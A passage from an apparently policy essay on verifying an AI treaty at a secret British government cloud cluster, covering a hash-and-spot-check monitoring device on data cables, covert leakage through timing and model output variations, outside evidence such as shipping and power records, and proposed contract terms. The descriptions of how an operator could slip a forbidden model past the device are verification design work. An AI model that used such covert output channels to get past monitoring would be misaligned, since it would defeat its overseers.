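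Their device would sit on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. It would first rewrite the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, including the message's exact timing. It would then hash the contents and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator kept the contents. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check the data and rerun the declared work to see whether it gave the same results.

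Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Simple optical splitters would divide the light in the cables, so Britain could see that only hashes were leaving and the inspectors could see that Britain had not changed them. When the device needed random numbers, each side would supply half of the calculation. If Britain misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

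The largest remaining leak is in the text that AI models write. A model's answers to the same question vary slightly, and an operator could use these variations as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full speed could leak a terabyte this way in under three days. By the same arithmetic, cluster A would need about a month to leak the 140-gigabyte model, and its chips couldn't train anything during that time.

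The designers say their device does nothing to find undeclared machines. It also can't stop a forbidden run inside the cluster, but only makes the results hard to get out. For that, they assume someone else is watching the building for hidden transmitters and other ways to communicate. They have not yet tested the device with real hardware, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

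A secret cloud is in some ways an easy place to install such a device, because it has few connections to the outside. But Cankaya and colleagues had in mind a data centre that sells chatbot services to outside customers, whereas GCHQ's analysts are on the same closed network as the machines. If the device were at the edge of that network, GCHQ could train a forbidden model and use it for years without any of the results passing through it. The device would have to go between the chips and the analysts' computers.

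GCHQ would then have to keep a copy of everything the analysts sent to or received from the cluster, for as long as the treaty required. Those copies would include intercepted messages that GCHQ might otherwise have deleted, as well as files from its allies. Any ally could refuse to let its files go to the secure facility, so the allies would have to consent before recording began.

### Evidence from outside the building

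The most useful evidence available without entering the site is the records of the chips' purchase and delivery. Nvidia and the company's parent hold many of the sales and shipping records in the United States, and British customs should have a record of the import. Washington could therefore check Britain's figure fairly well from within the United States. China could check it only if Washington or the treaty body shared the records.

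The utility that supplies the site holds its electricity records in Britain. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centres use a steady amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cold stores and telephone exchanges do too, and cluster A would need only about 2 megawatts. If it were on a military base that received a single electricity bill for the whole base, the bill would reveal little about the cluster. The British government could also order the utility to keep the records secret.

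Satellite images and spies are the only sources China could use without anybody's permission. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Even 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

Outside evidence can show that chips exist, and sometimes roughly where they are, but rarely what they are calculating. It would be most useful for deciding when to ask for an inspection, for example if American records showed more chips going to Britain than Britain had declared.

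### Terms for the cloud contract

The British and Australian contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know whether they allow the company to report its chips or admit inspectors. A government that expects to join an AI treaty could put the following terms in its next contract.

| Term | What the company would have to do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Keep a list of every chip's serial number and location, including broken ones | Customer state under the contract; home state, if its law requires the parent to keep the list |
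| Permission to report | Give the list to the host state, and to the home state for confirmation | Home state, if it requires the report by law; the company could use the term as a defence if the customer sued |
| Inspectors' access | Open the site, provide floor plans and staff, and allow monitoring equipment | Host state, with a warrant if necessary |
| Notice of moves | Announce any transfer in advance, 14 days under the strict draft | Host state within its territory; home state if American export controls apply |
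| Conflicting orders | Tell both governments, and leave the chips and records as they are until the governments have consulted | Each state's courts, but only if both states have put the rule into law |

Because Britain is both customer and host, its government would be the party least likely to sue the company for failing to reveal a forbidden run that GCHQ was hiding. The duties to count and report chips therefore need a second enforcer, and the United States is the only realistic candidate. It could fine the parent company under American law for a false list, whatever the British customer preferred.

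China could not enforce the contract, because it would not be a party to it. English law lets a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a term, but Britain would be very unlikely to grant that right to a rival. China could instead insist that the treaty oblige every member to include these terms. If Britain left them out, China would have a complaint against Britain without seeing the contract.

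The Pentagon's contracting rules, known as DFARS, contain a limited precedent. DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractors Activities are Subject* (2009) requires a contractor to notify the Pentagon immediately if any of its work becomes reportable under the American nuclear inspection protocol. DFARS's *Contract clause* limits this duty to certain contracts involving radioactive materials or nuclear power technology. Once notified, the Pentagon can decide whether to claim a national security exclusion and keep the inspectors away. Because this kind of notice can help a government block an inspection as easily as prepare for it, the company should also have to notify the treaty body.

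The rule for conflicting orders is the hardest to write. Washington might order the company to report cluster A while London orders it to say nothing. Leaving everything as it is would protect the evidence, but it would also let London block the report by stalling. The treaty could set a deadline, such as ten days, after which the company would send the disputed figures to the treaty body in confidence. A contract can't protect the company's engineers from prosecution for sending them, so Parliament would have to change the Official Secrets Act first.

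Existing contracts would also need amending. The press estimate of the value of Britain's contract suggests that it runs for ten years from 2021, until about 2031. The company could ask for more money to accept the new terms, unless Parliament imposed them by law.
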